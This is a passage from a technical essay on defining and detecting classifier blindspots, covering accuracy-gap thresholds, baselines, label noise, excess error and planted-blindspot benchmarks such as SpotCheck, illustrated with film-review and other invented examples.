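A language model could do the sorting more cheaply, but it adds another source of error. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) controls the false discovery rate when it tests hypotheses about how a model's behaviour has changed, and still lists its judging model's noise as a limitation. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, they will mostly make the gap look smaller, because some ordinary reviews will end up in the slice. The problem is more serious if both models misread the same sentences. A judge that misses the negation in "hardly a triumph"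 would leave out exactly the reviews that the classifier gets wrong, and a real blindspot could disappear from the results.

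## How large the gap must be, and compared with what

Suppose new reviews confirm that the film-review classifier is 80% accurate on slice A, the 600 reviews with negated praise, and 92% accurate overall. Chance no longer explains the 12-point gap, but whether it is large enough to call the slice a blindspot depends on the definition. Published definitions set different minimum gaps and measure them against different baselines.

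### Seven criteria applied to the same two slices

The last column of this table uses the measured 80% accuracy on both slice A and slice B (the 25 reviews with "gossamer") as the true accuracy, and counts each error as a loss of 1.

| Source | A slice counts if | Minimum gap | Slices A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Srivastava | its error rate is above the overall rate | Any | Both count |
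| Yu and colleagues | its average loss is above the overall average by more than ε | No value given | Both count if ε is below 12 points |
| Plumb and colleagues | performance is much lower than on the rest of the data | "Much", with no number | Unclear |
| Eyuboglu and colleagues | accuracy is more than ε below accuracy on the rest | 10 points in their experiments | Both count |
| *Measurement Under Selection* | error rates inside and outside differ by at least c on held-out data | 10 points | Both count |
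| Johnson and colleagues | accuracy is more than τ below accuracy on all inputs of the same class | 20 points | Neither counts if accuracy on the class is 92% |
| Hua and colleagues | accuracy is below a fixed δ | No baseline, and no value given for δ | Both count if δ is above 80% |

The criteria depend mainly on accuracy, which is the same for both slices, so they treat the two alike. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for listing a language model's weaknesses, requires accuracy to be significantly below a threshold τ, so a slice's size also matters. With τ at 90% and a 5% significance level, slice A would count and slice B wouldn't.

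Slice A is a blindspot if the minimum gap is 10 points but not if it is 20, and the researchers who chose these numbers don't argue for them. Johnson and colleagues did check how much their results depended on τ. They compared two search methods with a random sample of errors, and the three ranked in the same order at every value from 10 to 40 points, but one of the methods was significantly better than the random sample only when τ was 30.

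### The overall figure or the rest of the data

The overall accuracy includes the slice's own errors, so it is a slightly flattering baseline for a weak slice. Let w be the slice's share of the data D, and let R be everything outside the slice S. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{acc}(D)=w\,\mathrm{acc}(S)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{acc}(R)$$

Subtracting acc(S) from both sides gives the link between the two gaps:

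$$\mathrm{acc}(D)-\mathrm{acc}(S)=(1-w)\,\big[\mathrm{acc}(R)-\mathrm{acc}(S)\big]$$

Slice A holds 6% of the data (w = 0.06), so a gap of 12 points to the overall figure is a gap of 12/0.94, or about 12.8 points, to the rest. For slice B, the gap to the rest is 12.03 points. The choice of comparison makes little difference for slices this small, but for a slice that holds half the data, the gap to the rest is twice the gap to the overall figure.

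*Measurement Under Selection* reports a real slice of that size, from a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about codes in linked tables. The model got 65% wrong in the half where getting from a project to its code took three lookups, and 7.5% wrong in the half where it took one. The error rate on the three-lookup questions is 57.5 points higher than on the other questions, but only 28.75 points higher than the overall rate of 36.25%.

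A large slice may be unable to meet a gap threshold even if it contains every error. If the overall error rate is e and the slice holds a fraction w of the data, its error rate is at most e/w, so its gap to the overall figure is at most e(1 − w)/w. With the classifier's 8% error rate, a slice that holds half the reviews can be at most 8 points below the overall accuracy. Only slices with less than 29% of the data can have a 20-point gap.

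Johnson and colleagues use both baselines without noting the difference. Their formula compares a group of pictures with all pictures of the same object. But the example in their instructions to participants compares tennis rackets without people (41.2% accuracy) with tennis rackets with people (86.6%), a gap of 45.4 points. If 60% of the racket pictures had no people in them, the gap between that group and all racket pictures would be 18.2 points, which is below the paper's threshold.

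The sample used to estimate the baseline can matter as much as the formula. In one study, researchers usually saved labelling by estimating the accuracy for an object from the 100 pictures that best matched the words "a photo of" that object. When they used every picture of the object instead, the share of participants' descriptions that met the 20-point threshold fell from 51% to 37%. The best-matching pictures were probably easier than average, so accuracy on almost any other group would look low by comparison.

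### A slice made up mostly of a hard class

Positive reviews seldom contain negated praise, so slice A is probably almost all negative reviews. If the classifier is worse at negative reviews in general, its accuracy on slice A will be low even if negation makes no difference.

Suppose that 570 of the 600 reviews in slice A are negative, and consider two possible test sets. Both contain 10,000 reviews and 800 errors, as before:

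| Invented data | Balanced test set | Mostly positive test set |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 5,000, with 92% accuracy | 8,000, with 95% accuracy |
| Negative reviews | 5,000, with 92% accuracy | 2,000, with 80% accuracy |
| Accuracy on slice A | 80% | 80% |
| Gap to overall accuracy | 12 points | 12 points |
| Accuracy expected from slice A's mix of classes | 92% | 80.75% |
| Gap to expected accuracy | 12 points | 0.75 points |

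The expected accuracy is an average of the accuracies on the two classes, weighted by the slice's own mix:

$$\sum_y P(y\mid S)\,\mathrm{acc}(D_y)$$

Here D<sub>y</sub> is the set of all reviews with label y. In the mostly positive test set, this is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 95%, or 80.75%. The classifier does have a weakness there, but "negative reviews" describes it better than "negated praise".

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general form of this adjustment for comparing groups of people. The method reweights the whole population to match a group on some variable, such as the label or the input features, and compares the model's performance on the group with its performance on the reweighted population. The paper proves that matching on the label removes the gap if the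 groups differ only in their mix of labels and the model doesn't use group membership. If the inputs within a class also differ between groups, a gap will generally remain. Reviews with negated praise differ from other negative reviews by definition, so any gap left after the adjustment is due to the negation or to something that goes with it, such as length.

Johnson and colleagues avoid the problem by searching within one true class at a time, as do Plumb and colleagues with their search method, PlaneSpot. But comparisons within a class can't reveal a weakness that affects the whole class. In the mostly positive test set, the classifier gets one in five negative reviews wrong, yet a search that compared negative reviews only with one another might report nothing. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that their own adjustment may not distinguish a model that fits the data badly from one that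 does as well as possible.

### Accuracy, recall, F1 and loss

Accuracy within one true class is called recall, or sensitivity in medical research. It is the share of that class's members that the model labels correctly. A slice can have high accuracy but very low recall for the class that matters if that class is rare in the slice.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found such slices in a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model was 87% accurate on 22,281 test images and detected 47% of the enlarged hearts. They grouped the images by their embeddings and the model's predictions. In one group, which mostly showed tubes and other support devices, accuracy was 91% but the model detected only 15% of the enlarged hearts. In another, the model called nearly every image positive, so it detected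 98% of the enlarged hearts but was only 61% accurate, the lowest of any group. A search for low accuracy would rank the second group worst and miss the first.

On the same group of patients, a model can score below its overall result on one metric and above it on another. For Black patients, the model's accuracy was 83%, four points below its overall accuracy, but its recall was 60%, 13 points above its overall recall. Its ROC AUC was 0.86, the same as for all patients.

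F1, which combines recall with precision, depends on the mix of classes in a different way. Precision is the share of the texts the model flags that really belong to the class, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Take a toxicity classifier that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever the subject. These are its results on two invented slices of 2,000 comments each:

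| Invented data | Half the comments are toxic | 5% of the comments are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on toxic comments | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.3% |
| Precision | 94% | 46% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The first slice has lower accuracy and the second has a lower F1, even though the classifier treats toxic and harmless comments the same way in both. Only the two rates at the top of the table reflect that consistency.

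Improving one metric can also make another worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets, including one of toxic comments, to compare methods for improving performance on a model's weakest groups. Researchers in this area usually judge a model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Many define groups by both an attribute and a label, which makes this accuracy a kind of recall. On datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A developer who repairs a blindspot defined by recall should therefore check whether the model now flags too many inputs.

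Loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the model's confidence. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. If the film-review classifier were always 99% confident, its average loss at 92% accuracy would be about 0.38. On a slice where it was right every time but only 55% confident, the average loss would be 0.60. By Yu and colleagues' definition, that slice would count as a blindspot for any ε below 0.22. This may be useful as an early warning of trouble, but most people wouldn't call a slice with no errors a blindspot.

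### Counting excess errors

A gap measures how badly the model does on a typical member of the slice. A developer with limited time may care more about how many errors the weakness causes. A simple count is the number of errors beyond what we would expect at the overall rate:

$$\text{excess}(S)=|S|\,\big[\mathrm{err}(S)-\mathrm{err}(D)\big]$$

The excess is 120 − 48 = 72 errors for slice A and 5 − 2 = 3 errors for slice B. Suppose 4,000 of the film reviews are long and the classifier gets 11% of them wrong. The gap is 3 points, which is below every numerical minimum in the table of criteria, but the excess is 440 − 320 = 120 errors.

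| Invented data | Reviews | Errors | Gap to overall accuracy | Excess over the overall rate | Excess over the rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reviews | 4,000 | 440 | 3 points | 120 | 200 |
| Slice A: negated praise | 600 | 120 | 12 points | 72 | 77 |
| Slice B: one rare word | 25 | 5 | 12 points | 3 | 3 |

The last column is a better guide to what a repair could achieve. The other 6,000 reviews have an error rate of 6%. If the classifier did as well on long reviews as it does on those, it would make 200 fewer errors, and overall accuracy would rise from 92% to 94%. A long review that contains negated praise counts towards both slices, so a developer can't add their excesses together.

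Counting excess errors favours large slices, which may be too broad to repair as a unit. "Long reviews", for example, may combine several unrelated problems. Zeng and colleagues address this by arranging test questions in a tree, from broad abilities to narrow ones. They report a broad ability as a weakness only if the model also falls below the threshold on each of the main abilities beneath it. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, the method searches further down the tree for the part of algebra where the model is weak.

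Search methods differ in how they combine size and severity. SliceLine uses its weight α, while PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. Under PlaneSpot's ranking, Slice A would score 0.20 × 120, or 24. But a cluster of 4,000 reviews with exactly the average error rate would score 0.08 × 320, or 25.6, and rank higher despite having no excess errors. This happens because the score doesn't subtract a baseline, so it works best when the clusters are of similar size.

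### When overall accuracy is close to 100%

A fixed gap becomes harder to reach as a model improves. At an overall accuracy of 99.5%, a slice would need an error rate above 20.5%, or 41 times the average, to meet a 20-point threshold. Only a slice with less than 2.4% of the data could have an error rate that high.

A 10-point minimum would miss the gap between the classes in the three recent large models that Rajiv and colleagues tested on French reviews. The gap is only 4.8 to 7.6 points, but errors were 7 to 10.5 times as common on positive reviews as on negative ones.

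A ratio of error rates captures this better than a difference, but it is very sensitive to luck when the baseline contains few errors. Each of those models made only two mistakes on the negative reviews, and one more would reduce a ratio of 7 to 4.7. The ratio also can't get large when a model is poor, since a model that is wrong 40% of the time can't have an error rate more than 2.5 times as high on any slice.

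A fixed threshold, like the δ in Hua and colleagues' definition, doesn't adjust to the model's overall accuracy. If δ is 85%, the entire dataset is an error slice for a model that is 80% accurate overall, while a model that is 99.5% accurate could drop to 86% on some kind of text without having an error slice. A fixed threshold makes sense when the application sets a standard, for example if a company will use a classifier only where it is at least 95% accurate.

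### When the test set doesn't match real use

Overall accuracy depends on how common each kind of input is in the test set, and those proportions may be wrong. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) points out that, in an extreme case, overall accuracy can hide zero accuracy on a group with few members in the test data.

Yang and colleagues describe data as a mixture of groups whose shares can change between training and use. If a group g makes up a share β<sub>g</sub> of the inputs in use, and the inputs within each group stay the same, then

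$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{use}}=\sum_g\beta_g\,\mathrm{acc}(g)$$

Negated praise makes up 6% of the test reviews. If it made up 20% of the reviews the classifier handles in use, overall accuracy would be 90.2% instead of 92%, and slice A's gap to the overall figure would shrink from 12 points to 10.2. Its gap to the rest would still be 12.8 points, so the rest of the data is the steadier baseline when the slice's frequency is uncertain. Excess errors relative to the rest would rise from 77 to about 255 per 10,000 reviews, but would fall to about 6 if only one review in 200 contained negated praise.

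This calculation needs only an estimate of how common the slice is, which a developer can get by sorting a sample of unlabelled reviews from real use. It fails if the test reviews within the slice also differ from those in real use. For instance, a film-review test set without three-star reviews would be missing many lukewarm ones, such as "hardly a triumph, but I can't say I hated it", and reweighting can't restore them. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a dataset over-represents some inputs or labels, comparisons between groups can be invalid unless researchers make assumptions about how the examples got into it.

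### What evidence can settle

Zeng and colleagues call weakness "inherently a relative concept" and let the user choose the accuracy threshold, which might be high to find general areas for improvement or low to find extreme failures. On a set of maths problems, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements and 49.1% accurate at geometry that required trigonometry. With a threshold of 80%, both could count as weaknesses, but with a threshold of 60%, only the geometry would.

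No experiment can show that 60% is the right threshold, because the choice depends on what the threshold is for. A developer who wants to raise overall accuracy should care about excess errors in use. Someone deciding whether to trust the model on a particular review needs to know its accuracy on reviews of that kind, and has little use for a baseline. The choice of metric depends on which errors do the most harm. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that rely partly on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, though doctors insert the drains to treat the condition. If such a model misses a patient who has no drain yet, the error could be fatal, so even a small loss of recall on those patients may matter more than a large loss of accuracy elsewhere.

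Evidence can establish the quantities used in these decisions, such as the error rates inside and outside the slice, the slice's mix of classes and how common the slice is in use. It can also show whether a chosen threshold is realistic for the data. *Measurement Under Selection* sets a minimum gap of 10 points, but in simulations with the size and settings of its 160-question audit, the procedure confirmed a true 10-point difference only 3.3% of the time. The true difference had to reach about 36 points before the procedure confirmed it in 80% of simulations. With so few examples, the weaknesses the audit can find depend much more on the sample size than on the stated minimum.

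People will disagree about thresholds, so a report of a blindspot is more useful if it gives the counts behind the gap. For slice A, these are 120 errors in 600 reviews and 680 errors in the other 9,400, with each count broken down by true class. Readers can then compute any of the gaps in this section and apply their own minimum.

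## Whether the model is at fault or the inputs are hard or mislabelled

All of these gaps are calculated as if the labels were right. Suppose that 90 of the 600 reviews with negated praise (slice A) have the wrong label. A classifier that classified every review correctly would still score only 85% on the slice, because 90 of its correct answers would be counted as errors. Researchers disagree about whether a slice like that is a blindspot.

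Many published definitions count a group of inputs as a blindspot if the model performs sufficiently worse on it than on other inputs, even when the inputs are hard or mislabelled. Yu and colleagues, for instance, make no allowance for label noise. The main argument for counting every reliable gap is that wrong answers harm the people who rely on them, whether or not a better model could have avoided them. Other researchers count only avoidable errors, because no change to the model can remove the rest.

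The argument about users is good for hard inputs but fails for wrong labels. If a classifier labels a negative review as negative, the user gets the right answer. The prediction counts as an error only because someone mislabelled the review as positive in the test data.

### Excess error

The avoidable part of a model's error on a slice is its excess error, also called regret:

$$\text{excess error}(f,S)=\mathrm{err}(f,S)-\min_{g}\,\mathrm{err}(g,S)$$

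The classifier g can be any classifier that sees the same text, and the lowest error any of them can achieve is the Bayes error. Excess error here is measured against the Bayes error, whereas the earlier count of excess errors compared a slice with other reviews. If nothing in the text reveals which 15% of the labels are wrong, no classifier can have an expected error rate below 15%, so the perfect reader's excess error is zero.

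An ordinary classifier's true error rate e can be very different from its measured one. With two possible labels, the test marks an answer wrong if the answer is wrong and the label right, or the answer is right and the label wrong. If a share η of the labels are wrong and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, then

$$\text{measured error}=e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta$$

The measured error rate on slice A is 20%. If 15% of the labels are wrong (η = 15%), the true error rate e is about 7.1%, and roughly 84 of the 120 recorded errors are correct answers scored against wrong labels. The error rate on the other 9,400 reviews is 7.2%, so if their labels are right, the classifier does no worse on negated praise than on the rest.

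In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's expected error into three parts: noise, which comes from the data; bias, which comes from using a type of model that can't fit the pattern; and variance, which comes from chance differences in the training sample. They prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal error rates on both only if it gets more information or does worse than the best possible classifier. A developer who insisted on equal accuracy for a badly labelled slice and the rest of the data might therefore achieve it by making the model worse on the rest.

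Noise can also distort training. Some methods train a model to minimise its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) explains that one very noisy group can then dominate training, which does little to reduce the loss on the other groups. Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimising the highest excess loss instead.

### Estimating the lowest achievable error

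Nobody has the best possible classifier to compare the model with. A test set usually contains each text once, with one label, so it doesn't show how often other people would have labelled the text differently. Chen and colleagues note that without assumptions about the data, estimates of noise are not guaranteed to converge.

Researchers use stand-ins instead. Any person or model h that labels the slice can do no better than the best possible classifier, so

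$$\mathrm{err}(f,S)-\mathrm{err}(h,S)\;\le\;\text{excess error}(f,S)$$

If people misclassify 5% of slice A and the model misclassifies 20%, at least 15 percentage points of the model's error are avoidable. If people also misclassify 20%, the comparison is inconclusive, because a better classifier might outperform both. A stronger model can replace people in this comparison. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes training extra models to find the lowest loss on each group, but the result applies only to the type of model trained.

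Another proxy is agreement among annotators. If 60% of people would call a review positive and its label comes from one person chosen at random, no classifier can have more than a 60% chance of matching the label.

The lowest achievable error also depends on the information in the classifier's input. A post may be ambiguous on its own but clear to someone who has read its author's other posts. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled social media datasets using this kind of context, and three language models scored much higher on the new labels than on the originals.

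### What 100 annotators revealed

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs where only three of the original five annotators had agreed on the label.

Some pairs had no clear answer. One premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Of the 100 new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Other pairs had the wrong label. The original annotators had decided by three to two that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

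Nie and colleagues also tested BERT and eight similar models. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. This makes it tempting to blame the remaining errors on the data, but the comparison with people gives a different picture:

| Accuracy on the chosen pairs | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, new labels | MNLI, original labels | MNLI, new labels |
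|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 75% | 79% | 67% | 64% |
| Majority of 100 further annotators | 78% | 94% | 66% | 86% |

RoBERTa was about as accurate as people when scored against the original labels, but 15 points behind them on SNLI and 22 on MNLI when scored against the new ones, so the poor labels had hidden a real weakness. The human figures come from only 200 pairs per dataset, and a majority of 100 people is probably more accurate than one careful person. Still, the comparison shows that a slice can contain both many doubtful labels and many avoidable errors.

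### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets for wrong labels. They used a trained classifier's probabilities to flag suspicious labels, then showed flagged examples to five crowdworkers each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets, with rates of 2.9% for IMDb film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon reviews.

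A classifier with 92% accuracy would make 2,000 errors on the 25,000 IMDb test reviews, so the 725 reviews with wrong or disputed labels could explain more than a third of those errors. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for 173 of the 725, and there was no majority for the other 552. The true total may be higher, because nobody checked the reviews that the program hadn't flagged. When experts examined unflagged pictures from ImageNet, a large image dataset, they found problems with 16% of the labels.

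Annotators can make systematic mistakes, and a model can learn to reproduce them. On the ImageNet pictures whose labels the workers had corrected, NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. A model may therefore score best on the original labels because it reproduces the annotators' mistakes, so excess error is much more meaningful when researchers measure it on corrected labels.

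### Scores after relabelling

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, relabelled examples from four datasets and scored models again. The task in each dataset is to decide whether a text is consistent with its source. Four language models labelled 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing the answer or the label. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels in each dataset were wrong. On the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%, and its rank fell from second to eighth of nine.

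This procedure favours the large models. The researchers checked only labels that differed from the combined answer, so every correction moved a label towards that answer. Because GPT-4 had contributed to the combined answer, some of its ten-point gain may come from the procedure.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) cleaned samples of 15 benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. For 14 of the benchmarks, they report the share of the models' original errors that came from faults in the benchmark. This share was 75% for TabFact, where models judge whether a table supports a statement, 10% for a test of what pronouns refer to, and zero for two program-generated logic tests. A developer therefore can't use the label noise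 in one dataset to estimate it in another.

### Telling the explanations apart

A developer who has confirmed a gap can relabel some of the slice, run other models on it, and train on more examples of the same kind. These are the results we would usually expect:

| Reason for the low accuracy | New annotators | Other models | More well-labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Agree on a different label | Agree with one another but not with the label | Doesn't close the gap on the recorded labels |
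| Ambiguous texts | Disagree | Often disagree | Leaves a gap |
| Hard texts with clear answers | Agree with the label, perhaps after some effort | Stronger models do better | May narrow the gap |
| A weakness of this model | Agree with the label | Many do well | Usually narrows the gap |

The annotators should work without seeing the recorded label or the model's answer, and their sample should include reviews scored as correct. If they relabelled only the 120 errors in slice A, they would remove about 84 false errors but miss about six reviews where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong label. Accuracy would then be measured as 94% instead of 93%.

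A small sample may not show whether the model or the labels are at fault. If 15 of 100 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels in the whole slice is roughly 9% to 23%. The classifier's true error rate on slice A would be 13%, nearly twice the rate elsewhere, if 9% of the labels were wrong, but zero if 20% were. The slice has only 600 reviews, so it would be better to relabel them all.

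### Failures of one model and failures of all

If one model fails on a slice and others do well, mislabelling is probably not the cause. For example, Vendrow and colleagues asked models which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small answered with the first event more than 85% of the time on questions generated for this test, but other models had no trouble with the same style of question. Comparing two models also avoids the need to estimate noise. The lowest achievable error is the same for both, so the difference between their error rates equals the difference between their excess errors.

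When many models fail, the pattern across stronger and weaker ones is informative. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared 114 models on about 21,000 questions using a formula from educational testing. The probability that model m gives the recorded answer to question i is

$$P_{im}=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big)$$

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, θ<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability, b<sub>i</sub> is the question's difficulty and a<sub>i</sub> controls how steep the curve is. The curve goes from c<sub>i</sub> for very weak models to d<sub>i</sub> for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit it twice, once with d<sub>i</sub> fixed at 1 and once at 0. On a hard question with the right label, stronger models choose the recorded answer more often, so the curve with d<sub>i</sub> = 1 fits better. On a mislabelled question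 they choose it less often, so the curve with d<sub>i</sub> = 0 fits better.

GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious were mislabelled. It reached these verdicts by combining the judgments of several strong models, so the check isn't independent of the models under study. A question on which strong models share a misconception would look the same as a mislabelled one.

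The method needs variation between models, so it can't handle questions that every model gets wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied such cases with 66 image classifiers. All 66 missed 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all pictures. These figures imply that about 21% of the mislabelled pictures were missed by every classifier, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Someone collecting hard images would want only 11% of the shared failures, those in which the label was correct, the picture showed a single object, and no classifier named anything that was there.

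The evidence for language models is much thinner. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. It prints three of them, and all three have apparent defects. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't include. No clinician has checked the 107. *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a manual check of exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the questions had the wrong answer recorded. The others were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question. A failure that all models share is a good reason to check the label, but it doesn't show whether the label is wrong.

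Errors that several models share may still be avoidable. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested failed on the misleading HANS pairs, for example, but retraining corrected this failure in BERT.

### Whether more data would close the gap

When extra training data closes a gap on correctly labelled examples, the errors were avoidable. When the gap only narrows, a developer may want to know where it would end up. Chen and colleagues model a group's error rate after training on n examples as

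$$\mathrm{err}(n)=\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$$

The limit δ combines the noise with any bias that more data can't remove. Suppose a classifier's error rate on negated praise is 35% after training on 100 such reviews, 25% after 400 and 20% after 1,600. Each time the data quadruples, the gap between the error rate and 15% halves, so δ is 15%. But if the last figure were 19%, δ would be 10%. A test on 600 reviews has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these three measurements are too imprecise to distinguish a δ of 15% from one of 10%. Chen and colleagues also warn that δ is difficult to estimate from samples of practical size.

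### Wrong but unsure, and wrong but sure

Two classifiers that make the same 120 errors in slice A can pose very different risks, because sending low-confidence answers to a person would catch errors made at a confidence of 0.6 but not those made at 0.99.

A confident error is also a reason to suspect the label. In Nahum and colleagues' data, when the language models' combined confidence in a different label exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets developers filter out predictions that were almost correct. The remaining errors often point to wrong labels or badly defined classes, while the near misses may call for more training examples. It therefore makes sense to relabel confident errors early, and to take them most seriously if the labels turn out to be right.

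A classifier should have low confidence on ambiguous texts. For the pair about the parachute, no classifier can expect better than 50% accuracy. One that gives entailment and neutral a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. One that gives entailment 0.99 and neutral 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31. Neither can avoid the errors, but the second could avoid the extra loss by being less confident. Nie and colleagues tested nine models on the MNLI pairs, and all of them gave probabilities slightly further from the spread of human answers than equal probabilities for all three labels would have been.

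A model's confidence is normally available only after it has produced an answer. Mi and colleagues tried to predict errors beforehand, using the probability the model assigns to each word of the input. One of their measures is surprisal, which is −log₂ of a word's probability given the words before it. They trained small programs on such measures to predict whether a language model would misjudge an idiom, metaphor or similar expression.

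For Llama 3.1 8B on idioms, the best F1 score for detecting errors was 0.23 with simple likelihood measures, 0.41 with the new measures computed over the whole sentence, and 0.50 when the detector was also given the idiom's location. For Qwen2.5 14B, the three scores were 0, 0.06 and 0.28. These are improvements, but 0.28 is too low to rely on. For the three smallest models, the simple measures generally did about as well as the new ones. Some of the small models' very high scores also mean little, because a detector that flags every input scores 0.99 if the model is wrong 98% of the time.

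The method could help a developer decide which texts to send to a person, but it can't determine whether the model is at fault. The prediction programs learn from the recorded labels, so if annotators often mislabel unusual idioms, a program may learn to predict the annotators' mistakes along with the model's.

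## Whether discovery methods find real blindspots

A slice discovery method returns a list of candidate blindspots. Testing each candidate on new data can show which ones are false, but not how many real blindspots the method missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues note that finding those weaknesses is the problem the methods are supposed to solve.

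According to Plumb and colleagues, researchers had evaluated discovery methods in two ways. Some measured the size or error rate of the slices a method returned, but a random handful of misclassified inputs would also have a high error rate. Others checked whether a method could rediscover known weaknesses. If it returned one known weakness and nine unfamiliar slices, researchers couldn't tell whether the nine were new discoveries or false alarms.

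The remedy is to plant the blindspots. Researchers build a model with weaknesses they have chosen, then see whether a method can find them.

### How SpotCheck plants blindspots

SpotCheck, a test by Plumb and colleagues, generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text in various sizes, colours and textures. An image classifier learns to tell whether a picture contains a square. Each blindspot is a combination of five to seven features, such as a speckled background, a striped blue square and orange text. Only the training pictures in a blindspot have wrong labels, so the classifier learns to give wrong answers on such pictures. The pictures used to test the discovery methods all have correct labels.

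Plumb and colleagues trained 100 classifiers this way, with one to three blindspots each. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and close to 0% accurate inside them, so they probably had no other serious weaknesses.

The scoring compares the true blindspots B<sub>1</sub>, …, B<sub>M</sub> with a method's candidates C<sub>1</sub>, …, C<sub>K</sub>. Blindspot precision is the share of a candidate that lies inside a true blindspot:

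$$\mathrm{prec}(C_k,B_m)=\frac{|C_k\cap B_m|}{|C_k|}$$

A candidate belongs to a blindspot if its precision is at least λ<sub>p</sub>. Blindspot recall is the share of the true blindspot covered by all the candidates that belong to it, which together form the set U<sub>m</sub>:

$$\mathrm{rec}(B_m)=\frac{|U_m\cap B_m|}{|B_m|}$$

The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots with a recall of at least λ<sub>r</sub>, and the false discovery rate is the share of candidates that belong to no true blindspot:

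$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{\big|\{m:\mathrm{rec}(B_m)\ge\lambda_r\}\big|}{M},\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=\frac{\big|\{k:\mathrm{prec}(C_k,B_m)<\lambda_p\text{ for every }m\}\big|}{K}$$

SpotCheck sets both thresholds, for precision and coverage, to 0.8. Suppose someone planted a single blindspot of 600 film reviews with negated praise. A method returns one candidate with 300 reviews, 270 of them from the blindspot, and another with 250 reviews, 225 from the blindspot. Both have a precision of 0.9. If they don't overlap, they cover 495 of the 600 reviews, or 82.5%, so the method has found the blindspot even though neither candidate covers half of it. A third candidate with 40 blindspot reviews out of 100 would be a false discovery, which would make the false discovery rate one in three.

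### When the correct list isn't unique

Planted blindspots can have more than one correct description. Suppose a classifier fails on every review that is long, contains negation, or both. We could list its blindspots as "long reviews" and "short reviews with negation", or as "reviews with negation" and "long reviews without it". Both lists describe the same errors, but a method that returned one could score zero against the other. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by planting only blindspots that differ in at least two features, but nobody can impose that rule on the blindspots a real model already has.

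It is also difficult to decide how finely to divide the errors. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding error slices in tasks such as object detection, notes that a method's slices may split or merge the true ones, so recall depends on the rule for matching them. Earlier work therefore relied mainly on Precision@k, the fraction of the k most typical members of a returned slice that belong to the true one.

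### Results on shapes and photographs

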